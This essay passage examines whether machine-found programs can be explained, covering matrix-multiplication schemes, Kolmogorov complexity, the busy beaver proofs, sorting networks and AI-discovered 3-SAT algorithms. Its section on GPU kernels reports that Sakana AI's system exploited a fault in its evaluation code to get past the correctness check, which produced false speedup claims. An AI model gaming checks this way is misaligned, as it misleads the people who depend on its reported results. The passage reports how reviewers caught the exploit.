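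*Certified local rank and uniqueness barriers for a 48-term matrix-multiplication decomposition* (Agarwal, 2026) is probably the most informative study of the 48 products. It builds on work by Li, Wang and Hu, who found a formula for a family of these schemes. The coefficients contain a variable t, and every nonzero value of t gives a correct scheme. The formula is in a sense a shorter description, since one table covers infinitely many schemes. It also gives readers a reason not to look for meaning in the particular fractions of any one version, as with the shift by 30 in Aha!'s absolute-value program.

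Agarwal found that, for every t, the 48 factors from A, one in each product, fall into 16 groups of three. Within each group, any factor is a combination of the other two. This pattern seems to have an underlying reason, and A also has 16 entries, but Agarwal doesn't derive the number of products from it.

The other results show how isolated the scheme is. No two products share a factor, so no flips are possible, and a random walk that landed on this scheme would be stuck there. Turning it into a shorter scheme over the complex numbers would require changing at least 13 of its 48 products. Agarwal also proved that any 48-product scheme must replace at least nine of the 49 products in Strassen's nested scheme. So, unlike AlphaDev's programs, the 48-product scheme isn't a lightly edited version of something people already understand.

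### Is 47 possible in ordinary arithmetic?

None of these follow-up papers explains why 47 products are enough modulo 2. An explanation may exist in the specialist literature, but if so, it hasn't become a standard reference as Grochow and Moore's triangle has. The scheme has been public for only four years, and it took 19 years to describe the symmetry of Strassen's seven products.

Whether 47 products are enough over the complex numbers is a separate question. The research group Epoch AI includes it in a collection of open problems for AI systems. Epoch AI's *The Rank of the 4×4 Matrix-Multiplication Tensor* still listed it as unsolved in late August 2026, and nobody appears to have announced a solution since. Epoch AI thinks 48 is unlikely to be the minimum.

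It also warns that the problem might be "solved merely with scaled-up compute, yielding no mathematical insight". This is easy to imagine because the required answer has no field for an explanation. A solver submits a file with three lists of 47 rows, with 16 coefficients per row (2,256 in total). The file also specifies the number system for the coefficients, so that a program can check the scheme exactly. Epoch AI's *About FrontierMath* (2026) describes a second stage in which a mathematician confirms the solution, but that too is a check of whether the answer is right.

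This is a sensible way to judge the answer, since a table alone would settle the question as well as a table with an explanation. Someone else would then have to explain the table, probably for less credit.

### A machine-found method that people did explain

A more recent result shows that AI discoveries about matrix multiplication can be readable. Maier (2026), in *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2*, recounts that on 2 October 2026 OpenAI released a proof that the number of arithmetic operations needed to multiply N×N matrices need not grow faster than about N^2.25. Strassen's exponent was 2.81, and decades of refinements had brought it down to about 2.371.

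Unlike AlphaTensor's table, OpenAI's proof gave an argument that fast schemes exist but didn't construct any. Explicit constructions followed within a month. *Exposition of OpenAI's Matrix Multiplication in Exponent 9/4 (and an explicit algorithm)* (Shpilka, 2026) gave one on 27 October, and *Matrix Multiplication from Polynomial Packings* (Pass, 2026) gave another three days later.

Pass picked out the key step and explained it separately. Suppose someone wants to multiply one polynomial A by each of several others, P1, P2 and so on, up to P(c+1). That would normally take c + 1 multiplications. Instead, compute A times each of these c polynomials:

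P1 − zP2,  P2 − zP3,  …,  Pc − zP(c+1)

Multiply the results by 1, z, z² and so on, and add them up. Everything in the middle cancels, leaving

AP1 − z^c AP(c+1)

If c is large enough, the two remaining products involve different powers of z, so AP1 can be read off. Since the first multiplication gave AP1 − zAP2, we can then find AP2, from that AP3, and so on. This gives c + 1 products using only c multiplications.

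This alone saves nothing, because the new polynomials are slightly longer than the old ones. But part of one more product fits in the gap between the powers of z in AP1 and those in z^c AP(c+1), and a small symbolic factor keeps that product separate from the rest. The method now gives c + 2 results for c multiplications, and Pass shows how to repeat it in many variables until the saving is large enough.

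OpenAI's version of this step got three results from one multiplication, and Pass generalized it into a rule that gets c + 2 results from c multiplications. Other mathematicians extended the result to every field (a number system with ordinary division), including arithmetic modulo 2. They also showed that this type of argument can't give an exponent below 9/4.

The two AI systems had different tasks, so the later one wasn't necessarily better at producing readable work. AlphaTensor's reward depended on the length of the table (or its speed on a chip), and the reason a table works for one matrix size may not apply to any other. OpenAI's result covers matrices of every size, so its proof had to use a principle that works for all of them. The same was true of the skew-symmetric formula once people had guessed it.

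The readable method isn't a practical replacement for the tables, though. Pass calls the algorithm "galactic", meaning it would be worth using only for matrices far too large for any computer. Maier reports that on 24 November OpenAI released a preprint whose main theorem puts the exponent at exactly 9/4, which would rule out any further improvement. OpenAI says it has formalized this result in the proof-checking language Lean. The preprint also gives a lower bound for each fixed size, but for 4×4 matrices it is only 12 multiplications or divisions, so it doesn't help answer the question about 47.

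## Theory and enumeration: how hard a short program can be to explain

AlphaTensor's 47 products may lack an explanation because mathematicians haven't tried hard enough, or because no short explanation exists. In theoretical computer science, it can be proved in a few lines that some programs have no description much shorter than the program itself. This is probably the best general reason to expect optimized code to be unreadable.

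### A shortest program can't be compressed

The Kolmogorov complexity of a piece of data is the length, in bits, of the shortest program that prints it. The Soviet mathematician Andrey Kolmogorov proposed this measure in 1965. A string of a million zeros has low complexity because a short loop can print it. A million coin tosses, written as zeros and ones, almost certainly have a complexity of about a million bits, because there are far fewer short programs than strings of that length. Fewer than one in a thousand of those strings can have a program more than ten bits shorter than the string.

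A program is also a string of bits, so it has a Kolmogorov complexity too. Let p be the shortest program that computes some function, and suppose that another program, q, prints p. Then this is also a program for the function:

run q to get p, then run p on the input

Its length is the length of q plus a fixed number of bits, c, for the instructions that run one program and then the other. Since p is the shortest program for the function, it can't be longer than this one:

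length of p ≤ length of q + c

So q can be at most c bits shorter than p. The value of c doesn't depend on the function, so a shortest program that is a million bits long is almost as incompressible as a million coin tosses.

Ordinary code is far from this limit. File compressors shrink it easily because programmers repeat themselves, and the same repetition helps readers. The 12-instruction sorting network for three numbers uses one four-instruction pattern three times with different registers, so a reader has to learn the pattern only once. The 11-instruction kernel saves an instruction by breaking the last copy of the pattern. An optimizer that could reach the shortest possible program would leave no pattern for a reader to learn. If explaining a program means finding a shorter description of it, such a program has no explanation.

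### Short descriptions and useful explanations

Superoptimizers, though, minimize instruction count or running time on one processor, usually among straight-line programs, and don't produce shortest programs in Kolmogorov's sense. The proof requires a language in which a program can unpack and run another program, and straight-line code can't do that.

A shortest straight-line program can therefore be very repetitive. The ordinary sorting network for four numbers, which Ullrich and Hack proved can't be shortened, consists of the same four-instruction pattern five times, and is about as easy to read as machine code can be. When the goal is speed, the best code may even be more repetitive than the original. Compilers often copy the body of a loop several times so that the processor spends less time on jumps.

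The constant c also matters for programs this small. The 11-instruction kernel is 39 bytes, and a routine that unpacks and runs a program could easily be that long. If it is, the theorem implies nothing about the kernel.

A bigger problem with the inference is that an explanation can be longer than the code. The theorem sets a minimum length for a description, which doesn't stop a longer one from being helpful. Massalin's paragraph about the eight-byte signum program is many times longer than the program. A correctness argument also takes more space because it repeats things, names intermediate values and works through cases.

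Explanations also depend on what the reader already knows. Conditional Kolmogorov complexity accounts for this by measuring the length of the shortest program that prints the data when it can also read some background material. A string of coin tosses is incompressible on its own but trivial to describe to someone who already has it. Similarly, "the usual network without its unnecessary copies" is nearly a complete description of most of AlphaDev's fixed-length programs for a reader who knows sorting networks and Cruz-Filipe and Schneider-Kamp's rule.

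A description can also be very short and explain nothing. One example is "the first valid 47-product scheme for 4×4 matrices modulo 2, in numerical order". Each such scheme is a table of 2,256 bits, and the phrase specifies exactly one. A computer could in principle find it by trying up to 2²²⁵⁶ tables. Kolmogorov complexity ignores running time, so the phrase is an excellent description by that measure, but it doesn't explain why 47 products are enough.

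The same trick works for any superoptimizer that tries programs in order. "The first shortest program meeting specification S" describes its output completely, and the specification can be much shorter than the output. For example, a few lines with a loop can specify how to sort a hundred numbers, while a straight-line program that sorts them needs thousands of instructions. The proof about shortest programs still holds, because in a language with loops, a specification that a computer can run is itself a program for the function, so it can't be shorter than the shortest one.

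Optimal straight-line code can thus have very low Kolmogorov complexity and still be baffling. Kolmogorov complexity does not include the work of finding the program.

### Logical depth

In 1988 Charles Bennett, a physicist at IBM, proposed a measure of that work called logical depth. It is the time a computer needs to produce some data from a program close to the shortest possible. More exactly, it is the running time of the fastest program that produces the data and is at most s bits longer than the shortest, where s is a chosen margin.

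Data is deep if every near-shortest program for it has to run for a long time, and shallow otherwise. A million zeros are shallow because a short loop prints them quickly. A million coin tosses are shallow too, because the shortest program just contains the tosses and prints them. Bennett's example of deep data was a table of the positions of the moon and planets for every day of a century. It contains no more information than the equations of motion and the starting positions, but it saves its owner from having to calculate the positions.

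A good explanation of a program saves work in a similar way. A reader learns from the account of Massalin's eight-digit converter that the register holds four two-digit numbers after the first stage. They could work that out from the instructions, but it would take a while.

Depth fits better here than Kolmogorov complexity, but it still measures a computer's time rather than a person's. People have yet to explain the 47 products, although a computer can verify them almost instantly. Depth is also no use for very small programs. A short program can produce the 39-byte kernel quickly by printing its bytes, so the kernel is shallow however long the search for it took.

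No one can calculate the depth of the 47-product table either. The brute-force search is extremely slow, but flip-graph searches find schemes of this size much faster, and a short formula might produce one immediately. Proving that no such formula exists would be very hard, because no algorithm can compute Kolmogorov complexity in general.

### What a computer can decide about two programs

Some questions about programs are hard for a more basic reason: no general method can answer them. But equivalence can always be decided for straight-line code on fixed-width numbers, because the code always finishes and a computer could in principle try every input. Two 64-bit inputs have about 3.4 × 10³⁸ combinations, which would take about 10²² years to test at a billion per second. Solvers avoid this by reasoning about a formula that represents the code instead of running every case.

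People can't always work out quickly what a short program does. Any logical formula can be written as straight-line code made of AND, OR and NOT instructions, and that code always returns zero exactly when the formula is never true. Checking whether the code is equivalent to a program that always returns zero is therefore coNP-complete. AI systems found a faster algorithm for the related 3-SAT problem in October 2026, but there is still no known method that is fast for every formula as the number of input bits grows.

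Cases that are hard for a solver aren't necessarily hard for people. The 64-bit multiplications that were hard for STOKE's solver take a person only a line of school algebra.

With loops and unlimited memory, equivalence becomes undecidable, meaning that no algorithm gives the right answer for every pair of programs. To see why, take any program M and build this one around it:

```
read a number n
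run M for n steps
if M has stopped by then, return 1
otherwise return 0
```

This program always finishes. If M never stops, the program is equivalent to one that just returns 0, and otherwise it is not. An algorithm that could decide equivalence for all programs could therefore decide whether any program M eventually stops. That is the halting problem, and Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no algorithm solves it.

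Real computers have finite memory, so the question is decidable for them in principle. But one kilobyte of memory has 2⁸¹⁹² possible contents, which is too many to try.

A particular loop can be easy to understand despite undecidability. For example, Neri's 14-instruction sorting program has a loop and is easy to explain. The theorem guarantees that hard programs exist, but it doesn't establish how large or how common they are. To find out, people have gone through every program of a given size.

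### Every machine with five states

The programs they studied are Turing machines, a simple model of a computer. A Turing machine has an endless tape of cells, each holding 0 or 1, and a head that reads one cell at a time. The machine is always in one of a few states. For each combination of current state and symbol read, a rule gives the symbol to write, the direction to move the head and the next state.

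Here is a machine with five states that Heiner Marxen and Jürgen Buntrock found in 1989:

| State | If the cell holds 0 | If the cell holds 1 |
|---|---|---|
| A | write 1, move right, go to B | write 1, move left, go to C |
| B | write 1, move right, go to C | write 1, move right, stay in B |
| C | write 1, move right, go to D | write 0, move left, go to E |
| D | write 1, move left, go to A | write 1, move left, stay in D |
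| E | stop | write 0, move left, go to A |

Marxen and Buntrock's five-state machine stops after 47,176,870 steps if it starts in state A on a tape full of zeros. In 1962, the mathematician Tibor Radó asked for the largest number of steps that an n-state machine can take before stopping, now called the busy beaver value S(n). The first four values are 1, 6, 21 and 107. Blanchard, Briggs and colleagues (2025), in *Determination of the fifth Busy Beaver value*, proved that Marxen and Buntrock's machine holds the record for five states.

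A line-by-line trace of this machine would have 47 million lines, but there's a much shorter explanation. The machine keeps returning to state A with its head just to the left of an unbroken block of 1s. The length of the block determines what happens next:

| Length of the block | Length of the next block |
|---|---|
| 3k | 5k + 6 |
| 3k + 1 | 5k + 9 |
| 3k + 2 | none, the machine stops |

Starting from an empty tape, the lengths are 0, 6, 16, 34, 64, 114, 196, 334, 564, 946, 1,584, 2,646, 4,416, 7,366 and 12,284. The last number leaves a remainder of 2 when divided by 3, so the machine stops. If the remainders after the initial zero were random, the machine would get this far about once in 200 tries. Luck may be the best explanation for the record, since the machine is famous only because it ran for so long.

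To prove that no other machine runs longer and then stops, Blanchard and colleagues had to show that every machine still running after 47,176,870 steps runs forever. There are about 16.7 trillion possible tables with five states, but most differ only in the names of the states or in rules the machine never uses. For example, a machine that stays in state A and moves right whenever it reads a 0 will never use its other nine rules on an empty tape. That argument covers 794 billion tables. After such reductions, 181,385,789 machines remained.

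The team wrote programs called deciders, each of which can prove that a whole family of machines never stops. Most look for a set of situations that includes the starting one but no stopping ones, and that the machine can never leave. In the terms used for superoptimized code, a decider is a general rule. The deciders settled all but 13 of the machines.

### The 13 exceptions

Those 13 needed individual proofs. Georgi Georgiev, a programmer nicknamed Skelet, already knew of all of them. His 6,000-line Pascal program had gone through the five-state machines in 2003 and left 43 unsolved. The program was undocumented, so others found its results difficult to verify, though one of its methods later became important in the proof.

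Skelet #1 behaves chaotically for more than 5.41 × 10⁵¹ steps and then settles into a loop. No computer could get that far by simulating it one step at a time. Skelet #10 counts using Fibonacci numbers.

Skelet #17 took the longest to resolve. Blanchard and colleagues describe it as a disguised Gray code, a way of counting in binary that changes only one digit at a time. Xu (2024) explains in *Skelet #17 and the fifth Busy Beaver number* that every attempt to place it in a known category had failed. A contributor called savask had already translated its behaviour into rules for changing a short list of numbers, which starts as 0, 2, 4, 0. Xu then proved that the list never reaches a point where the machine stops. The machine's table has ten entries, but the version of this argument for Coq, a program that checks proofs, is almost 7,000 lines long.

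The search for S(5) began in earnest with a two-day competition in Dortmund in 1983. Allen Brady, who had proved the value for four states, predicted in 1990 that nobody would ever prove the value for five. Daniel Briggs started analysing some of Skelet's machines by hand in 2010. In March 2022 Tristan Stérin launched bbchallenge, an online project to complete the proof, and a contributor known as mxdys released the complete Coq proof in spring 2024.

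By the time the paper appeared, about 400 people had exchanged some 135,000 messages on the project's chat server. The paper has 19 named authors, and most contributors had no academic affiliation. The proof has about 38,000 lines, including the imported proofs for individual machines. A reader who trusts Coq needs to check only the 121 lines that state the theorem and its definitions. As with a superoptimized program checked by a solver, it's much easier to be sure of the result than to understand why it's true.

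AI has since sped up some of this work. According to the July issue of BusyBeaverWiki's monthly newsletter, *TMBR* (2026), Marcelo Fornet used Claude to translate the proof into Lean, a much easier task than finding a proof. By 14 July, only the proofs for Skelet #1 and Skelet #17, the two machines people had found hardest, were left. The proof for #17 was finished two days later and the one for #1 on 25 July.

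### Antihydra

With six states, the list of machines grows to about 33 billion. One of them, which mxdys picked out in June 2024, has the name Antihydra. Another contributor, Racheline, soon worked out what it does. Leaving out the details of the tape, it carries out this procedure:

```
start with h = 8 and c = 0
repeat until c is -1:
    if h is even, add 2 to c
    if h is odd, subtract 1 from c
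    multiply h by 1.5 and round down
```

The first values of h are 8, 12, 18, 27, 40, 60 and 90, and the corresponding values of c are 2, 4, 6, 5, 7, 9 and 11. The machine stops if at any point h has been odd more than twice as often as it has been even.

This resembles the Collatz problem of whether repeatedly halving a number when it's even, and tripling it and adding 1 when it's odd, eventually takes every starting number to 1. In both cases the rule is easy to apply, but it's very hard to prove anything about the pattern of odd and even numbers it produces.

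It's easy to make a good guess about Antihydra. If h were odd or even at random, c would go up by 2 or down by 1 with equal probability, so on average it would rise by a half each time. Let r be the chance that c ever falls one below its current value. Either it does so immediately, or it first rises by 2 and then has to fall by 3, so

r = 1/2 + r³/2

The relevant solution is about 0.618. BusyBeaverWiki's *Antihydra* reports that people have simulated the procedure for 2³⁸ rounds, after which c is above 2³⁷. From there, the chance of c falling back to −1 is below 0.618 raised to the power 2³⁷, a decimal with more than 28 billion zeros after the point. Contributors call this sort of conclusion "probviously" true, but h isn't random, and nobody has a proof.

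Antihydra is therefore easy to read but hard to predict. A programmer can understand the procedure above in a minute, and the published derivation shows step by step that it matches the machine. A better explanation of the table wouldn't make the machine much easier to predict, because the remaining difficulty is in the arithmetic.

The same is true of machines that people design. A 25-state machine stops if and only if Goldbach's conjecture is false, meaning that some even number above 2 isn't the sum of two primes. In an October post, theHigherGeometer (2026) reported a 230-state machine that stops if and only if ZFC, the standard axioms of mathematics, contains a contradiction. By a theorem of Kurt Gödel, ZFC can't prove that this machine runs forever unless ZFC is contradictory. The machine's purpose is still easy to state, because its designers built it to search for a contradiction.

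Antihydra is still unsolved, but progress on the other six-state machines has been quick. Blanchard and colleagues counted about 1,214 unsolved machines in September 2025. According to the September issue of BusyBeaverWiki's *TMBR* (2026), the list fell from 964 on 8 September 2026 to 797 on 30 September, largely because of AI solvers. BusyBeaverWiki's *BB(6)* lists 608 as of 30 October, counting equivalent machines only once.

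### Programs that people notice because they are hard

Antihydra is difficult because it has a loop with no limit on how long it runs or how large its numbers grow. Straight-line code, the usual output of superoptimizers, has no loops, and its numbers have a fixed maximum size. Length doesn't account for the difficulty, since about 35 bits are enough to pick Antihydra out of 33 billion machines, while Massalin's signum program takes up 64 bits and can be explained in a paragraph.

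Antihydra and the Skelet machines are also far from a random sample, because people studied them after every general method had failed. Among five-state machines, about one in 14 million needed its own proof. For six states, Blanchard and colleagues had about 2,000 individual proofs by 2025, and 1,214 machines were still unsolved. Together these make up about one in ten million six-state machines. The number of difficult machines rose from 13 to more than 3,000, but their share hardly changed. This comparison is rough, because the deciders improved between the two counts and many of the easy machines do almost nothing. Still, it suggests that adding a state makes the hardest programs much harder without making the typical one much harder.

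Code written to a specification is selected differently. BusyBeaverWiki notes that people discovered the smallest known machines of Antihydra's kind "in the wild" rather than constructing them. Antihydra had no specification, so Racheline had to work out what it computes before anyone could ask why it might run forever. Someone reading a sorting kernel knows from the start that the numbers should come out in order, and can look for the reason they do.

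Even when a program has a specification, there may be no good reason why the program meets it. Many programs test whether a 64-bit number is prime by using seven fixed numbers, the largest of which is 1,795,265,022. Each one exposes most numbers that aren't prime, and no non-prime below 2⁶⁴ passes all seven tests. Jim Sinclair found these seven by searching, and computers have verified them against a complete list of the non-primes that might have passed. Mathematicians understand the test very well, but nobody can explain why those seven numbers suffice. A superoptimizer could find constants like these too, and a maintainer would have to treat them as a lookup table.

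A superoptimizer is much less likely to produce something like Antihydra. Tools such as Souper accept a replacement only if the solver finishes its proof, usually within a time limit. If one of them found a faster program whose correctness depended on an unproved fact about odd and even numbers, the solver would run out of time and the tool would reject the program.

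## Comparisons across size: from sorting networks to whole algorithms

Counting the hard cases among Turing machines gives only a rough idea of how legibility changes with size. Sorting networks allow a cleaner comparison because they all do the same job, and people have designed them for anywhere from two inputs to thousands, sometimes by following a rule and sometimes by searching.

### A rule for every size

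One of the oldest rules for building sorting networks comes from a 1957 US patent application. It adds an input to a network by comparing the new value with each existing output in turn. Building a whole network this way takes n(n − 1)/2 comparators for n inputs, or 120 for 16. jix.one's *Proving 50-Year-Old Sorting Networks Optimal* (2021) quotes the inventors as saying that engineers could do better "by the use of skill". Their own eight-input network had 21 comparators instead of the 28 the rule requires, but they had no general method for finding such networks.

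In 1968 Ken Batcher published a much better rule. It sorts each half of the inputs separately and then merges the two sorted lists. To merge them, it takes these steps:

- Merge the items in odd positions (first, third and so on) from both lists.
- Merge the items in even positions in the same way.
- Interleave the two results and compare neighbours, leaving out the first and last items.

Suppose the sorted halves are 2, 5, 6, 9 and 1, 3, 7, 8. The odd positions merge into 1, 2, 6, 7 and the even ones into 3, 5, 8, 9. Interleaving gives 1, 3, 2, 5, 6, 8, 7, 9. The last comparators then put the pairs (3, 2), (5, 6) and (8, 7) in order, which completes the sort.

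Considering only zeros and ones is enough to show why this always works. Each sorted list is a run of zeros followed by a run of ones, so its odd positions hold as many zeros as its even positions, or one more if the number of zeros is odd. The odd-position merge therefore has zero, one or two more zeros than the even-position merge. The interleaved list is already sorted if the difference is zero or one. If the difference is two, exactly one pair of neighbours is the wrong way round, and the last comparators fix it.

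Batcher's network has 63 comparators for 16 inputs and 24,063 for 1,024 inputs. At four instructions per comparator, the larger network comes to about 96,000 instructions. The argument above covers the whole program, so a reader doesn't have to trace it line by line. A reader could also predict that deleting the last comparators of a merge would leave some neighbours in the wrong order.

### Sixteen inputs in 60 comparators

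In 1969 Milton Green found a 16-input network with 60 comparators, and nobody has found a smaller one since. Here it is, with the lines numbered from 0 to 15. Each comparator puts the smaller value on the lower-numbered line, and comparators in the same layer can run at the same time.

```
layer 1    0-1   2-3   4-5   and so on, up to 14-15
layer 2    0-2   1-3   4-6   5-7   8-10  9-11  12-14 13-15
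layer 3    0-4   1-5   2-6   3-7   8-12  9-13  10-14 11-15
layer 4    0-8   1-9   2-10  3-11  4-12  5-13  6-14  7-15
layer 5    1-2   4-8   7-11  13-14 3-12  5-10  6-9
layer 6    1-4   2-8   7-13  11-14
layer 7    2-4   11-13 3-8   5-6   7-12  9-10
layer 8    3-5   6-8   7-9   10-12
layer 9    3-4   5-6   7-8   9-10  11-12
layer 10   6-7   8-9
```

The first 32 comparators have an obvious pattern. They compare lines that are 1 apart, then 2, 4 and 8 apart. In binary, each pair of line numbers differs in exactly one digit.

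Each of these layers preserves the order that the earlier ones set up. If a ≤ b and c ≤ d, then the smaller of a and c is at most the smaller of b and d, and the same goes for the larger ones. After four layers, changing a 0 to a 1 in a line's binary number therefore never gives a line with a smaller value. For example, line 5 (0101) can't hold a larger value than line 7 (0111) or line 13 (1101). Of the 65,536 ways to put zeros and ones on 16 lines, only 168 satisfy this condition.

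The other 28 comparators, which have to sort those 168 patterns, don't follow the rule, but they still have some structure. Ten of them form two copies of the ordinary four-input network, one on lines 1, 2, 4 and 8 and the other on lines 7, 11, 13 and 14. The network is also its own mirror image, so replacing every line number i with 15 − i gives the same set of comparators.

That leaves 18 comparators with no obvious plan. The mirror symmetry and a few similar shortcuts reduce the check to about 30 cases, which a patient reader can work through by hand. The result is a dull argument that the network is correct. It doesn't explain why 28 comparators are enough to finish the sort, or suggest how to build a network for 32 inputs.

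Green's network is three comparators shorter than Batcher's but much harder to explain. Batcher's network for 1,024 inputs is about 400 times as long as Green's but still easier to explain. In these cases, the amount of repeated structure predicts difficulty far better than length does. Removing redundant copy instructions from the machine code, as AlphaDev did, wouldn't change this, because the network would still compare the same lines in the same order.

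The smallest networks may not follow any rule. According to jix.one, the best known networks for small sizes came from systematic trial and error, and those for 13 or more inputs came mostly from computer searches. The best known size has been proved minimal only up to 12 inputs. "Best" can also mean either the fewest comparators or the fewest layers, and *Joint Size and Depth Optimization of Sorting Networks* (Fonollosa, 2018) showed that no single network achieves both for 10 inputs. The smallest network has 29 comparators but needs eight layers, while a network with only seven layers needs at least 31 comparators. Someone looking for a pattern would first have to choose which of the two kinds of network to study.

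In 1983, mathematicians found a rule whose networks grow more slowly with the number of inputs, n, than Batcher's. Its constant factor is so large that, according to Donald Knuth, Batcher's method is better unless "n exceeds the total memory capacity of all computers on earth".

Programmers can use Batcher's rule to split a large input into small blocks and then sort each block with a network found by search. With 1,024 inputs and Green's network for each block of 16, this saves 3 comparators in each of 64 blocks, or 192, over Batcher's rule alone. The saving is less than 1%, but the part without a rule stays at 60 comparators however large the input gets. A computer can test that part on all 65,536 zero-one inputs, and a reader only has to understand how the blocks fit together. Massalin's decimal converter stays readable for a similar reason, because each stage ends with something easy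 to describe.

### Repetition in ordinary source code

Ahmad Jbara and Dror Feitelson tested how repetition affects human readers in *On the Effect of Code Regularity on Comprehension* (2014). They gave people different versions of the same function, with tasks that required understanding it. Some versions were much longer and had more branches, but repeated the same structure. These could be easier to understand than the shorter versions. Jbara and Feitelson explain this by saying that readers who have worked out the structure once can recognize it the next time.

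This result fits the comparison between Batcher and Green very well, but the experiment used ordinary source code. In an optimized sorting kernel, the reader also has to remember which register holds what. Repetition probably helps there too, although copies of a pattern that differ only in their registers might be easy to misread.

### A circuit with 100 cells

Features other than repetition can also be missing. In 1996 Adrian Thompson, a researcher at the University of Sussex, used simulated evolution to configure a corner of a reprogrammable chip so that it could tell a 1-kilohertz tone from a 10-kilohertz one. The circuit had at most 100 cells and no clock to synchronise them. Thompson's program repeatedly varied an 1,800-bit configuration, tried each version on the real chip and favoured those that separated the tones best.

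Fewer than 40 of the cells mattered. A few of these had no connected path to the output, yet the circuit worked less well when Thompson held them at a constant value. They must have influenced their neighbours physically, perhaps through the power supply or small changes in timing. The configuration also worked less well in a different corner of the same chip.

Thompson and Paul Layzell later analysed the circuit using electronic measurements. They could describe its feedback loops and how it reacted when an input pulse ended. They could not fully explain how it timed the pulses, which lasted thousands of times longer than a signal takes to pass through a cell.

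The 1,800 bits amount to 225 bytes, which is shorter than many sorting routines. But the wiring diagram leaves out part of what makes the circuit work, so even a perfect line-by-line trace of the logic would be incomplete. This is much less of a problem for superoptimized machine code, because processor manufacturers work hard to make each instruction do what the manual describes, whatever the neighbouring circuits are doing.

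### GPU kernels that fooled the tests

AI systems now also write GPU kernels, programs that run the same calculation on thousands of processing threads at once. These kernels are usually longer than a sorting kernel, but they are written in languages such as CUDA, an extension of C++. They have loops, variable names and often comments, so comparing their line counts with those of assembly code would be misleading.

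The best-known failure is from February 2025, when the Japanese company Sakana AI announced a system called the AI CUDA Engineer and reported that the system's kernels were often 10 to 100 times as fast as standard code. Within days, people who looked at the published kernels found that some of the speedups were false. One kernel, supposedly 150 times as fast as the code it replaced, was about three times slower. Lucas Beyer, an AI researcher, reported that a language model had found the problem in 11 seconds.

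Sakana AI then acknowledged that its system had exploited a memory fault in the evaluation code, which let some kernels avoid the correctness check. As with the faulty programs in Kowalewski's thesis on STOKE, people found an error by reading the code that the tests had missed. Finding such an error can take much less effort than explaining a correct program, because the reader only needs to find one place where the code must be wrong.

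Some machine-written kernels come with a partial explanation. In 2025 a Stanford group led by Anne Ouyang had a language model describe each optimization in plain English before writing the code for it. For a convolution kernel (an operation common in image processing), the group published the ideas from each round, over which the kernel went from about 20% of the standard library's speed to about 180%. A reader can follow those steps much as they can follow Bansal and Aiken's walkthrough of the linked-list loop, but the descriptions don't prove that the code does what they say.

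### An algorithm for 3-SAT

A whole algorithm can be far more complicated than any of these programs. In October 2026, AI systems from OpenAI and Anthropic each found a new algorithm for 3-SAT, the problem of deciding whether some choice of true and false values for the variables in a logical formula makes the formula true. The formula is a list of clauses that must all be true. Each clause joins three variables or their negations with OR.

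The obvious method tries all 2ⁿ combinations for n variables. Under the exponential time hypothesis, every algorithm needs at least 2^(cn) steps for some constant c above zero. Researchers had used the hypothesis since 1999 to argue that many other problems are hard. The new algorithms refute it, because their exponent grows more slowly than any constant multiple of n.

Both companies formalized their results in Lean, so there is little doubt that the results are correct. How well people understood them at first is less clear. The public record page for Anthropic's *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) carries the label "Human understanding: some parts". According to the page, an internal Claude model found the core algorithm on 16 October, using 14 million tokens of output and no human input. Anthropic's researchers then worked with Claude to improve the presentation.

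On 30 October, four days after OpenAI's announcement, *Lowered crossover points of Anthropic's subexponential 3-SAT algorithm* (Majdoddin, 2026) gave a clear account of the main idea. It describes the whole method in terms of one problem, the clique sum. The problem has K nodes, with a line between every two of them. Each line carries a string of bits, and each node has a table that gives a number for every combination of strings on its lines. The task is to multiply the K numbers together for each possible choice of strings, then add up the products.

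A small example shows what this has to do with logic. Take three nodes, so there are three lines, and let each line carry a single bit: x, y or z. Consider the formula

(x or y) and (y or z) and (z or x)

Each node handles one clause, and its table contains 1 if the clause is true and 0 if it's false. The product is 1 only if all three clauses hold, so the sum counts the solutions. There are four, since at most one of the variables can be false. Each table is also a 2×2 matrix:

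```
M = | 0  1 |      M × M × M = | 1  2 |
    | 1  1 |                  | 2  3 |
```

The diagonal of the last matrix adds up to 4. With three nodes, the clique sum is just matrix multiplication.

With more nodes, every node shares a string with every other, so working through them takes a lot of computation in any order. Each pair of nodes must agree on the string between them. Anthropic's algorithm rewrites these conditions as a sum of terms with plus and minus signs, and each term takes little computation in its own order. The algorithm then merges nodes into groups and applies the same method to the groups.

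The trick already gives a small gain with four nodes. If each line has N possible strings, Majdoddin shows that one round takes about N^3.93 steps, given the latest results on matrix multiplication, while every method of the two older kinds needs at least N⁴. One ingredient is the eight-square identity, an early nineteenth-century formula that writes the product of two sums of eight squares as another sum of eight squares.

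### Where the square root comes from

The running time involves the square root of a logarithm, which looks arbitrary until one follows the repetition. Each additional level squares the number of nodes the method can handle and divides the exponent by √2:

| Levels added | Number of nodes | Exponent, relative to the start |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | K | 1 |
| 1 | K² | 0.71 |
| 2 | K⁴ | 0.5 |
| 3 | K⁸ | 0.35 |
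| 4 | K¹⁶ | 0.25 |

Squaring the number of nodes doubles its logarithm and divides the exponent by √2, so the exponent is inversely proportional to the square root of that logarithm. For a formula with m clauses, this leads to a running time of 2^O(m/√log m).

This general rule predicts, for instance, that cutting the exponent to a tenth means going from K nodes to K¹⁰⁰. That makes the algorithm useless on any real computer, as several people quickly worked out. Szeider, in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, calculated that the algorithm in the main text of OpenAI's paper tries every combination unless the formula has more than about 2^(10¹⁰) variables, a number OpenAI's paper doesn't give. A version in the appendix of OpenAI's paper tries every combination below 2^131,071 variables and clauses.

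Majdoddin made a similar calculation for Anthropic's algorithm and worked out how much each part of the construction contributes. For formulas with as many clauses as variables, the original version beats the best older methods only above about 2^33,858 clauses. Several improvements bring that down to 2^420, still more than the number of atoms in the observable universe.

Another researcher, Tulsyan, independently arrived at 2^33,858 a day earlier, and Majdoddin's calculation exactly reproduces one of Szeider's figures. Within four days of the algorithm's publication, people could therefore predict the effect of changing it, and their predictions agreed. Specialists had already met much of the standard for legible code.

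However, it's hard to know how much of this was human understanding, because Majdoddin used two Claude models to search for and develop the proofs, run the calculations and draft the text. Majdoddin chose the research questions and decided which statements to keep.

The paper also proves a limit for a class of algorithms that includes Anthropic's. In a model that keeps only the main term of the running time, no algorithm in the class can help with general 3-SAT below about 2^6,000 variables, whatever constants its designer chooses. We learn more about the method from this limit than we would have from a faster version, because the limit shows what a practical algorithm would have to do differently.

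### What the simpler proofs left out

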